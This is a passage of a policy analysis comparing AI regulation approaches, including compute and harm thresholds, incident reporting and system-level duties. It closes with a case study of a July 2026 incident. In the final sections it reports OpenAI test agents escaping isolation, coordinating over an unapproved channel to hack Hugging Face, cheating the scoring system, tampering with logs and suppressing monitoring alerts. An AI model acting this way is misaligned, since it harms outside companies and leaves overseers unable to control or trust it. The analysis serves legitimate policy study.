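Fifteen of the 20 measures are already in commercial use in some form. They include metering each request, identifying customers, filtering outputs, limiting the rate of use, restricting an agent's actions and suspending accounts. The least developed include cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which still needs research. Companies also offer tools for reporting capability tests, but none of these tools proves that a company ran the test as described.

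"In commercial use" means only that a product exists. Ansari separately rated how well each control would work against people trying to defeat it, at three levels of skill and resources, up to those of a state. The table shows how many of the 20 controls he rated adequate against a hostile user and against a hostile organisation that runs the model.

| Opponent | Low resources | Medium | High (state level) |
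|---|---|---|---|
| User of the service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Organisation running the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is low because an organisation that runs a model on its own computers can switch off most of the controls. Someone who retrains a model can also remove the safeguards trained into it. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or an account suspension, can still work after retraining if the attacker doesn't also control the platform. Nobody can apply platform controls to a downloaded model running on a private computer.

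Ansari made these ratings alone, by judgment rather than experiment. A second rater checked the availability of seven controls and agreed exactly on five. Still, the ratings suggest that a legislature could impose most of these duties now on companies that offer models through hosted services and intend to comply. The duties would do little against a hostile government or a criminal group with its own copy of the weights, so they can't replace securing the weights or testing the model.

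### Fresh testing after a material change

A test result applies to the system that the evaluators tested. If the company later replaces the model or gives the system access to a bank account, someone has to decide whether the old result still counts.

American law gives little guidance on when a change to a model should trigger new duties. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets each large developer describe in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed that much. The act also uses the phrase "material modifications", but to describe training that counts towards the compute threshold. The summary of the Great American AI Act lists both "material modification" and "substantial modification" as defined terms but doesn't explain how they differ or what duties would follow from each.

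The EU Act defines a substantial modification of a system as a change that the supplier did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines instead give a company that modifies someone else's model a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That test would not work for systems, because a change such as giving an agent permission to spend money uses no training compute.

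A better definition would cover any change that could let the system do something serious that the last test didn't cover. A new model, a tool that can alter outside data, or the removal of a human approval step would usually qualify. A much larger computing budget would too, since AISI found that it lets the same model complete much longer hacking tasks. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not. The company would record each change and its reasons for retesting or not, and an auditor would check a sample.

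Many AI products change every day, and nobody can fully assess them that often. One solution is to assess a range of configurations in advance. The EU Act already exempts changes from reassessment if the supplier planned and documented them in its first assessment. A company might test its system with up to 50 agents and any of 40 approved tools, and then change it freely within those limits.

Automated tests cost little to repeat once they exist. Repeating GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy network every week would cost around $100,000 a year. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a small integrator might not be able to. Trials with human novices are too slow for any company to repeat every week, so companies would have to save them for the largest changes.

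Changes that nobody decided to make are harder to deal with. For example, an agent may build up memories over months or find a new way to combine its tools. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with that of the version the company assessed. Without these records, the company can't tell a lasting change from the ordinary randomness of a language model.

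Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't meet the Act's requirements, and so can't lawfully go on sale. The EU adopted the postponement after they wrote in April 2026, so this conclusion will have little practical effect before December 2027. The requirements may also be very hard to meet. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet developed good ways to evaluate drift in systems with many agents, which could leave some companies with no accepted way to prove that their product complies.

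### Use inside the company

A duty that begins at release does not apply while a developer uses a model only in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The danger may come from the model, the company's other models, or the way its staff use them together. Since no customer receives the model, the company doesn't "deploy" it under the state laws and need not publish a release report.

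Internal use is already partly regulated. In California, large developers must cover it in their frameworks and regular risk summaries. The Great American AI Act would require frameworks to cover decisions about both internal and external deployment. Ansari cites research finding that Europe's AI Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what the duties would mean when a company runs a model in-house.

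The simplest remedy is to start the duties at first serious use, whether inside or outside the company. Developers run many small experiments, so the law would need to define serious use clearly. The definition might cover any agent that can alter the company's main code, reach the weights of other models, spend money or act on the open internet without approval for each step. The company would then have to limit the agent's permissions, log its actions and retest it after material changes, just as it would for a product. It could send its report to a regulator in confidence, since publication might reveal its research. Compliance would be easier in one respect for internal use than for a public product, because the developer controls both the model and the system around it.

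Even this would be too late for dangers that arise during training, such as theft of the weights or a model learning to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users will have little ability to notice such deception. Limits on permissions are a partial answer because they work even when nobody notices the deception. For example, an agent with no access to the payment system can't move money through it. But the limits block only actions that someone thought to restrict, and they don't stop a model from giving bad advice to people who trust it.

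### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can send email but can't open the records. Each passes its own test. If the two can exchange messages, an attacker who controls the second might use it to get the records from the first and email them out. Errors can also build up when agents work in sequence. If ten agents each independently make a serious mistake 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such mistake is almost 10%.

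Nannini and colleagues found that no EU instrument requires a classification of the risks from such compound systems. They call for a classification covering errors that spread from agent to agent, agents that are safe individually but cause harm together, unclear responsibility, and small changes that add up over time. Existing assessment methods handle these risks poorly. For example, a company might list everyone its main agent could affect but overlook people affected by another agent that the main one passes work to.

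The problem is worse when an agent can find new tools while it runs. The EU Act relies on written agreements between the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its components. An agent may pick a tool from a company that has no contract with the supplier, and the supplier's assessment will then no longer cover all the tools the agent uses.

Gardhouse and colleagues regard this as a weakness of what they call "artifact-centric" regulation, which attaches duties to a separate technical object on the assumption that its risks can be identified in advance. They count systems as well as models among these objects, so their criticism also applies to system-level duties if the law treats the system as a fixed product to be tested once. They think California and New York avoid part of the problem by considering the developer's size, but miss capable agents from smaller firms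 as a result. Both states still use training compute to decide which models count, however, so they have moved only partly away from regulating the technical object.

When one company connects the agents, the law can require it to test them together, with the permissions and communication channels they will have in use. The company could also restrict its agents to tools on an approved list and control the messages that pass between them. The approved list would make some agents less useful, since part of their appeal is that they can find a tool nobody thought to give them.

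When agents from different companies meet on the open internet, no single company has assembled the system, so nobody can test it in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators watch how agents behave in practice instead of relying on occasional reports, and that a central body such as the EU's AI Office pool the information companies already have to provide. That body might then notice that several minor incidents at different companies had the same cause. But they doubt that the AI Office has enough staff even for its present work. It had about 125 employees in late 2025, in six units, only some of which enforce the rules on AI agents.

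## What do the harm thresholds in state frontier bills do?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all refer to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A legislature could use such a threshold to decide which companies a law covers, to define the risks that covered companies must plan for, or to trigger a duty or penalty after something goes wrong. In these three states, coverage depends on training compute, and the harm threshold affects only what covered companies must plan for and report.

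### Compute inside the definition of harm

The three laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words, as the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly show. It is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer will materially contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

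Because a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, harm from a smaller model can't meet this definition. Suppose a company's only model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and it helps a terrorist group release a pathogen that kills 1,000 people. None of the three acts would require the company to have planned for this or to report the deaths. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but don't require it.

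The harm threshold determines which risks a covered large developer's safety framework has to address. The framework can leave out discrimination, small frauds and most other everyday harms.

The definition also helps determine what a developer must report after an event, but it doesn't make the catastrophe itself punishable. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed has the same maximums and also penalizes failing to hire an auditor. A developer that met these requirements would owe no penalty under these provisions, even if its model contributed to 1,000 deaths. Neither act gives victims a new right to sue, though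 both leave existing rights in place.

A bill introduced in Michigan in June 2025 comes closer to making harm a trigger. The Michigan Legislature's *Artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025), or HB 4668, would let the attorney general ask a court for an order against a large developer whose activities "present an imminent critical risk", even if the developer had broken no other rule. But the bill still defines a large developer by the cost of compute. The company must have developed one model with at least $5 million of computing power and spent at least $100 million on computing power for its models within 12 months.

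### Where each bill draws the line

The bills use three similar terms. "Critical harm", used in California's vetoed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, means the damage itself, while Michigan's "critical risk" and the enacted laws' "catastrophic risk" mean the prospect of damage. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The SB 1047 entries refer to the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the original RAISE entries refer to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

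| Bill or law | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Causal wording | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
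| Original RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's use, storage or release of the model, with a stricter test if another person inflicts it | Weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| HB 4668 (Michigan, introduced 2025) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities "will result in" the harm | Weapons; cyberattacks by a model or with its help; crimes by a model with limited human intervention |
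| SB 53 (California), amended RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities "will materially contribute to" the harm | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from the developer's or user's control |

An earlier version of SB 53 set the victim threshold at more than 100, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California lowered it while weakening other parts of the bill. The change matters little for planning, because a company would take much the same steps to prepare for a pathogen that kills 60 people as for one that kills 110. It matters more after an event, when someone has to count the victims.

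The word "material" leaves companies more room for interpretation than the threshold of 50 victims does, because the definition gives no minimum probability. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people, and a 1 in 2 chance of contributing to an accident that seriously injures 60. Either event would exceed the threshold, and the expected number of victims is 100 for the pandemic and 30 for the accident. The developer could argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance is too small to be material, and an agency could use the same numbers to argue that it is material.

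Because the harm must come from a single incident, harm that builds up slowly does not count. If criminals used a model in 1,000 unconnected attacks on hospitals, each causing $5 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no attack would come near the threshold. Lawyers might argue over whether a coordinated campaign is one incident or many.

The enacted laws have a larger gap in how they treat hacking. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, this excludes an attack in which an expert closely directs a model to shut down a power grid, whatever the damage. Michigan's bill would include a cyberattack that a model only assisted, and SB 1047 would have included precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. The federal FRONTIER Act, in the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan,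 adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". A regulator could check this more easily, by searching for the information instead of deciding what an expert knows.

The state laws exclude a risk if it comes from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), this exclusion follows the advice of Newsom's expert group to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The exclusion sensibly doesn't let a developer excuse its model's help with a nerve agent by showing that a rival's model gives the same help.

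According to the same legislative analysis, SB 53 once had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities", which lawmakers folded into "catastrophic risk". The "catastrophic risk" definition includes a capability, expert-level help with a weapon, and a behaviour, evading control. A developer therefore can't apply it before release without testing what the model can do, which involves all the difficulties of capability tests.

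### What a company must report, and when

The term "critical safety incident" decides when the reporting deadline begins to run. All three laws recognise four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
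- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The threshold for some incidents is much lower than 50 victims, and one injury is enough if a loss of control caused it. But the theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody has been hurt. This exclusion is strange, because a warning is most useful between the theft and the first attack. Earlier versions of SB 53 were broader, but lawmakers limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm" to meet opponents' objections.

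| Bill or law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| Original RAISE Act | Critical harm, or certain events that give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of it | 72 hours after learning of the event or having grounds for a reasonable belief |
| HB 4668 | Incidents that the developer's own protocol says it will report | None fixed in the bill |
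| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery |
| Amended RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred or having grounds for a reasonable belief |
| SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after having grounds for a reasonable belief |

The three enacted laws also give a developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, once it finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The California committee's example is a company that detects its model has helped develop a biological weapon. The police should hear about that, but the statute may not require the company to tell them. If nobody has used the weapon, there may be no "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and so no critical safety incident to report. A court might interpret those words broadly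 enough to cover this case. A legislature could settle the matter by applying the 24-hour rule to any imminent danger that a developer discovers, whether or not an incident has happened.

California's 15-day deadline also runs from when a developer has "discovered" an incident, while the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois may run from when it has good grounds to suspect one, which might be a week earlier. From 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois acts take effect, a developer active in all three states will usually have to meet the shorter deadline anyway.

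### Europe counts more kinds of harm

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no numerical threshold for harm. It covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, if they can spread widely and come from the most capable general-purpose models. A model that deceived millions of voters could pose a systemic risk in Europe without killing anyone or destroying property. The same deception would not meet the definition in the American state laws, because they do not list lost votes or mass deception as harms.

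The Act also defines a "serious incident" much more broadly than the states define a critical safety incident. An incident qualifies if the AI system led "directly or indirectly" to one death or to serious damage to a person's health, to property or to the environment. It also qualifies if the system led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

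The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the kind of incident. A developer that follows it sends a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harms. Theft of a model's weights counts as a breach, so the developer would report it within 5 days even if no one had been hurt.

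The wider European list requires more of developers. They can count deaths and estimate repair costs, but there is no agreed way to measure damage to society as a whole, and two honest companies could reach different conclusions about the same model. The American list is easier to apply but leaves out many of the public's worries about AI. Some vagueness is tolerable in a law that only makes companies plan and report, because a mistaken report does little harm. Vagueness would be much harder to defend if a loosely defined harm could stop a release or lead to a large fine.

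### The duties that legislators removed

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used their definitions of critical harm to limit what developers could do. Under the RAISE Act, a New York bill, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also had to put safeguards in place against that risk. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce these rules before anyone was hurt, and could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

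SB 1047 had a similar ban on release. Before training, developers would also have needed safeguards against theft, a way to shut the whole model down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it, an obligation lawyers call a duty of care. If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, at $100 million, that is $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts New York later chose.

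None of these duties is in the three enacted laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and its successor took what the Assembly committee called "a very light-touch approach". New York Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. The compromise dropped the ban on deployment.

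The most common legal complaint about the ban was that companies couldn't tell what it prohibited. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", a term for rules that a company can break without being careless. That label is only partly right, because although the attorney general would not have had to prove that the developer knew of the danger, the risk would have had to be shown to be unreasonable. Courts usually judge reasonableness by comparing a risk with the burden of avoiding it.

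Under a well-known American formula for this comparison, a precaution is necessary if its cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, where *L* is the size of the loss and *P* is how much the precaution reduces its probability. If a safeguard costs $20 million and the possible loss is $10 billion, leaving the safeguard out is unreasonable when it would cut the probability by half a percentage point, which prevents $50 million in expected losses, but acceptable when it would cut the probability by a tenth of a point, which prevents only $10 million. No test of a frontier model can distinguish between reductions of those two sizes with any confidence.

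This is a good argument against large fines in close cases. It is weaker against the ban as a whole, since some cases aren't close. A company that released a model without safeguards after its own tests showed that novices could use it to make a pathogen would have had trouble calling the risk reasonable. Under the current laws, the attorney general would have to find some other violation.

If a company's own framework promises not to release a model above some danger level, that promise is legally binding. But the company chooses the promise and may change it. After a material change, New York gives the company 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. A developer could therefore weaken its promise, release the model the next day and publish the justification almost a month later, provided that it had made no misleading statements and had published the required risk summary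 with the model.

The causation test, by contrast, became looser. The original RAISE Act had a special test for harm inflicted by another person, such as a terrorist who used the model. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced. The amended act has no such test, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the remaining standard in both New York and California as broad. Developers had good reason to fight over causation when it could affect whether they were allowed to release a model. The definition now leads mainly to planning and reporting requirements, so a broad standard burdens them much less.

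There was a stronger case for keeping the shutdown requirement. A developer can build a way to shut down its own servers before it knows how dangerous a model will be, and an inspector can test whether the shutdown works, so nobody has to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. The shutdown can't stop copies that thieves or customers run on their own computers. The enacted laws require large developers to describe how they will respond to critical safety incidents, but a developer could comply without including any way to shut the model down.

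### A harm trigger with no compute line

Legislators could remove compute from the definition and regulate harm from any AI system. A simple version would apply to every company whose system materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The company would have to report the event, give investigators its records, fix the system before using it again and compensate the victims.

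Regulating by harm threshold instead of training compute would cover much of what compute thresholds miss, including small biological models, agents that an integrator built from someone else's model, and frontier models trained efficiently enough to stay below 10^26 operations. Developers of harmless systems would face no compliance costs, however much compute they used. A harm threshold would also stay relevant longer, since 50 deaths will be as serious in 2030 as in 2026, while 10^26 operations will produce far more capable models. It would address both of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

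It would fail his other requirement, that the state not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A law whose first duty begins with the first disaster does nothing directly to prevent that disaster. A quiet period beforehand would also be weak evidence of safety. Even if catastrophes happened once every three years on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in a given three-year period.

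Supporters could reply that the threat of paying damages makes companies careful in advance. Ordinary liability law already works this way, without a compute threshold. Minnesota's HF 4532 would strengthen it by letting people harmed by AI seek damages in court, according to a summary on the legislative tracker track.mn. But this threat deters companies only if victims can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay, and both are doubtful in a catastrophe.

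It is difficult to prove that a company's model contributed to a catastrophe because catastrophes usually have several causes. Suppose a group releases a pathogen after asking three companies' models for advice, reading published papers and hiring a trained biologist. Investigators may need months to find the group, by which time the companies may have deleted the conversations. If one of the models ran on the group's own computers, there may never have been a log. Even with a full record, each company can argue that the group would have succeeded without its model. The phrase "materially contribute" in the enacted laws helps because several companies can contribute at once. A statute could go further and presume that a company contributed if it failed to keep required records. But the duty to keep records would have to start before the harm, so the law would need some other trigger to decide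 which companies have that duty.

Liability deters a company less when the harm could exceed what it can pay, even if victims can easily prove their case. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a company has $10 billion, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million a year, to society. It is worth only 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, to the company, which can't lose more than it has. If victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, its value to the company would fall to $15 million. A company guided only by expected damages would therefore reject a $100 million safeguard that prevents five times its cost in harm. A start-up with $50 million would have almost no financial reason to buy any safeguard, which is a problem for a rule whose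 main attraction is that it covers small companies.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay some of the cost before any harm occurs, because an insurer would charge more for a dangerous system and might insist on tests. But insurers would have no past catastrophes to base prices on, and few could cover $100 billion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where a company's conduct also risked a catastrophe too large to compensate. The company would then pay for that risk while it still had money. This would require a smaller injury that leads to a lawsuit, and an estimate of how much worse the harm could have been.

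Some legislators want to reduce liability instead. A separate Illinois bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and met conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. Because this protection would apply only to harms above the threshold, a developer could owe damages for a small accident caused by ordinary carelessness but not for a disaster caused by the same carelessness.

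Duties could also apply to any system predicted to pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This would solve the timing problem, but every developer would have to determine whether its system was that dangerous, which it could do only by testing the system's capabilities or studying how people would use it. Michigan's imminent-risk provision applies the same idea more narrowly. A court judges the risk using evidence about one company, and only when the danger is imminent. A legislature could extend this provision to developers of any size without creating new paperwork for thousands of harmless companies.

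### What near-miss reports can add

Reporting near misses, which are events that could have led to serious harm but didn't, would let regulators act before a disaster. The original RAISE Act covered events such as theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting without a user's request. Each counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That test would have excluded an agent that tidied a folder without being asked, but probably not one that copied its own weights to an outside server.

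The enacted laws list four kinds of incident, and only deception of the developer clearly counts before anyone is harmed. Restoring the wider list would be the simplest way to improve these laws. Regulators would learn of a theft in time to warn likely targets. Investigators could also collect logs before companies deleted them, which would make causation easier to prove if an attack followed.

Near misses are also more common than catastrophes, so regulators could learn from them sooner. If reports rose from 15 one year to 30 the next, a gap that large would occur only about 4% of the time if the events were independent and the underlying rate hadn't changed. But reports could also double because companies looked harder or people used the models twice as much. Developers would have to report usage too, so that regulators could tell whether a model had become more dangerous or was just being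 used more.

Companies will report more candidly if a report doesn't immediately become evidence against them. One model is aviation, where American pilots can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and in return get protection from some penalties for unintentional violations. The state AI laws already exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but this secrecy means other developers may not hear about a weakness they share. New York will publish its first anonymous summary in 2028 and Illinois by the start of 2029, so a regulator that learned of a new method for stealing model weights would need a faster way to warn the rest of the industry.

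Even a good reporting system can't detect a deception that the developer has missed, some disasters may come without warning, and reporting doesn't set aside money for victims. The law also still needs a rule for who is covered, because companies have to know before anything goes wrong that they must keep logs and watch for near misses. Most reports would concern trivial faults if that duty applied to every company that uses AI, but a threshold of 10^26 training operations would exempt a small company with a dangerous biological model.

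## How would each kind of rule have applied to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody was hurt, no customer was using the agents, and the law that deals most directly with such events may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. It is therefore a useful test of the alternatives to compute thresholds.

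### The attack

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, and nobody told them to leave or to attack another company.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

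The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

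California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force at the time. It requires reports only of incidents involving models above the compute threshold, as LexBlog notes.

At least one of the models was probably above the threshold of 10^26 operations, but this is an inference from outsiders' guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on LessWrong, suggests that GPT-5.6 may have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The model would fall below the threshold only if that guess were 13 times too high, which is possible because outsiders overestimated the compute behind many Claude models.

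The event also had to fit one of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require injury, death or catastrophic harm, so they don't cover an attack that hurt nobody and exposed five datasets.

It is less clear whether the attack fits the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to bring out hacking, not deception. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED reported in July, when it said the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

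Evidence of deception came out a month later. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the joint investigation, wrote that agents spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A regulator could call this deceiving the developer, since OpenAI relied on the scores and logs to know what its models were doing. OpenAI could reply that fooling a scoring program is ordinary cheating and didn't help the agents escape.

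Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the act also requires that they did so in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as dangerous conduct, but its text doesn't settle whether this attack showed such an increase in risk. California could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company together, unnoticed by their developer, made a much larger disaster more likely. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get a better test score and did limited damage.

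IT之家's account of Sam McCandlish's December statement includes the doubtful claim that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That would be correct if every model involved was below the threshold, but the definition of an incident was at least as large an obstacle as compute. Even with a threshold of 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, three of the four incident definitions would not have fitted the attack, and the fourth would have been open to dispute.

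The act keeps such reports confidential, so people outside the company and the state can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that doesn't show it filed a report under SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two older, more general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. Neither law depends on training compute, a capability test or a minimum number of victims.

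In the unfair-competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta argues in the nuisance claim that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

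No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. The nuisance claim may be the harder one to prove, because the state has to connect the agents' attack on one private company to a right the public shares.

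California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders to change how the company works. Those orders could call for better isolation and monitoring, which SB 53 does not directly require.

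General law therefore let the state act, but only after the attack. OpenAI had no specific rule beforehand about how to contain a hacking test. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI about the attack, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General as *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Iowa has no frontier AI law of its own. In September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

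### Under a capability trigger

A capability trigger would have helped only if someone had already shown that the models could carry out an attack like this. Lawfare reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. This warning suggests official concern but is not a test result. Another warning came in April, when an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to. A trigger that assesses each model separately would not have counted that escape as evidence about OpenAI's models.

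The result would also have depended on the threshold. A law that covered only models able to break into a hardened network on their own would probably have missed GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed AISI's Zero Energy test. Yet Sol took part in the successful attack on Hugging Face, which also involved a stronger model and hundreds of agents running at once. The comparison is imperfect because Hugging Face's defences may have been weaker than those in the test, but it supports testing agents in the numbers and combinations a developer will run.

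Timing is a more basic problem for the unreleased model, because OpenAI was still measuring the model's hacking ability when the attack happened. If a law required containment only after a positive test result, that requirement might not yet have applied. The score might also have been unreliable, because according to Greenblatt the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours.

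Capability laws would lead to more tests of this kind, many with safeguards off. These laws therefore need containment rules that apply to every test of a dangerous ability, whatever the result. The rules should also cover outside evaluators, since AISI and others run similar tests.

### Under a duty on the deployed system

OpenAI's evaluation was not "deployment" under SB 53, because OpenAI gave no third party access to the models. A duty that began at release would have covered the public version of Sol but not the unreleased model. The public version had its safeguards on, so testing it would have provided little information about the version that attacked Hugging Face.

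The EU AI Act has a similar gap. It excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before a company puts it on the market or into service. That exclusion may cover the unreleased model, but it would be harder to apply to Sol if OpenAI had already put Sol on the EU market.

SB 53 does address internal use, through large developers' risk summaries (described in LegiScan's *CA SB53*) and the safety frameworks those developers must follow. If OpenAI promised in its framework to isolate models during dangerous tests and failed to do so, the state might have had a claim under the act even without a reportable incident.

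A rule that began at first serious internal use would come closer to covering the attack, depending on how it defined serious use. If it covered only agents with permission to act on the open internet, OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that the rule didn't apply until its agents escaped, because they had no such permission. The law should instead cover agents based on what they could do if their isolation failed, or name hacking evaluations with safeguards off as serious use.

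A system-level law could have required OpenAI to have tighter network access, regular security testing of its research systems, better monitoring and alerts, and a central process for responding to incidents in place before the evaluation began. OpenAI's technical report lists all of these among the changes it made or planned after the attack. It is less certain that these measures would have stopped the attack. OpenAI already had isolation that it expected to work, and in October it reported that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

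### Under a harm threshold

The known damage was far below $1 billion. The five datasets alone would have reached that threshold only if they were worth more than $200 million each on average. Hugging Face's costs for investigating and repairing the breach would also count, but no public information suggests that they came close to $1 billion. A law that imposed duties only after a loss of that size would have required nothing of OpenAI before or after the attack.

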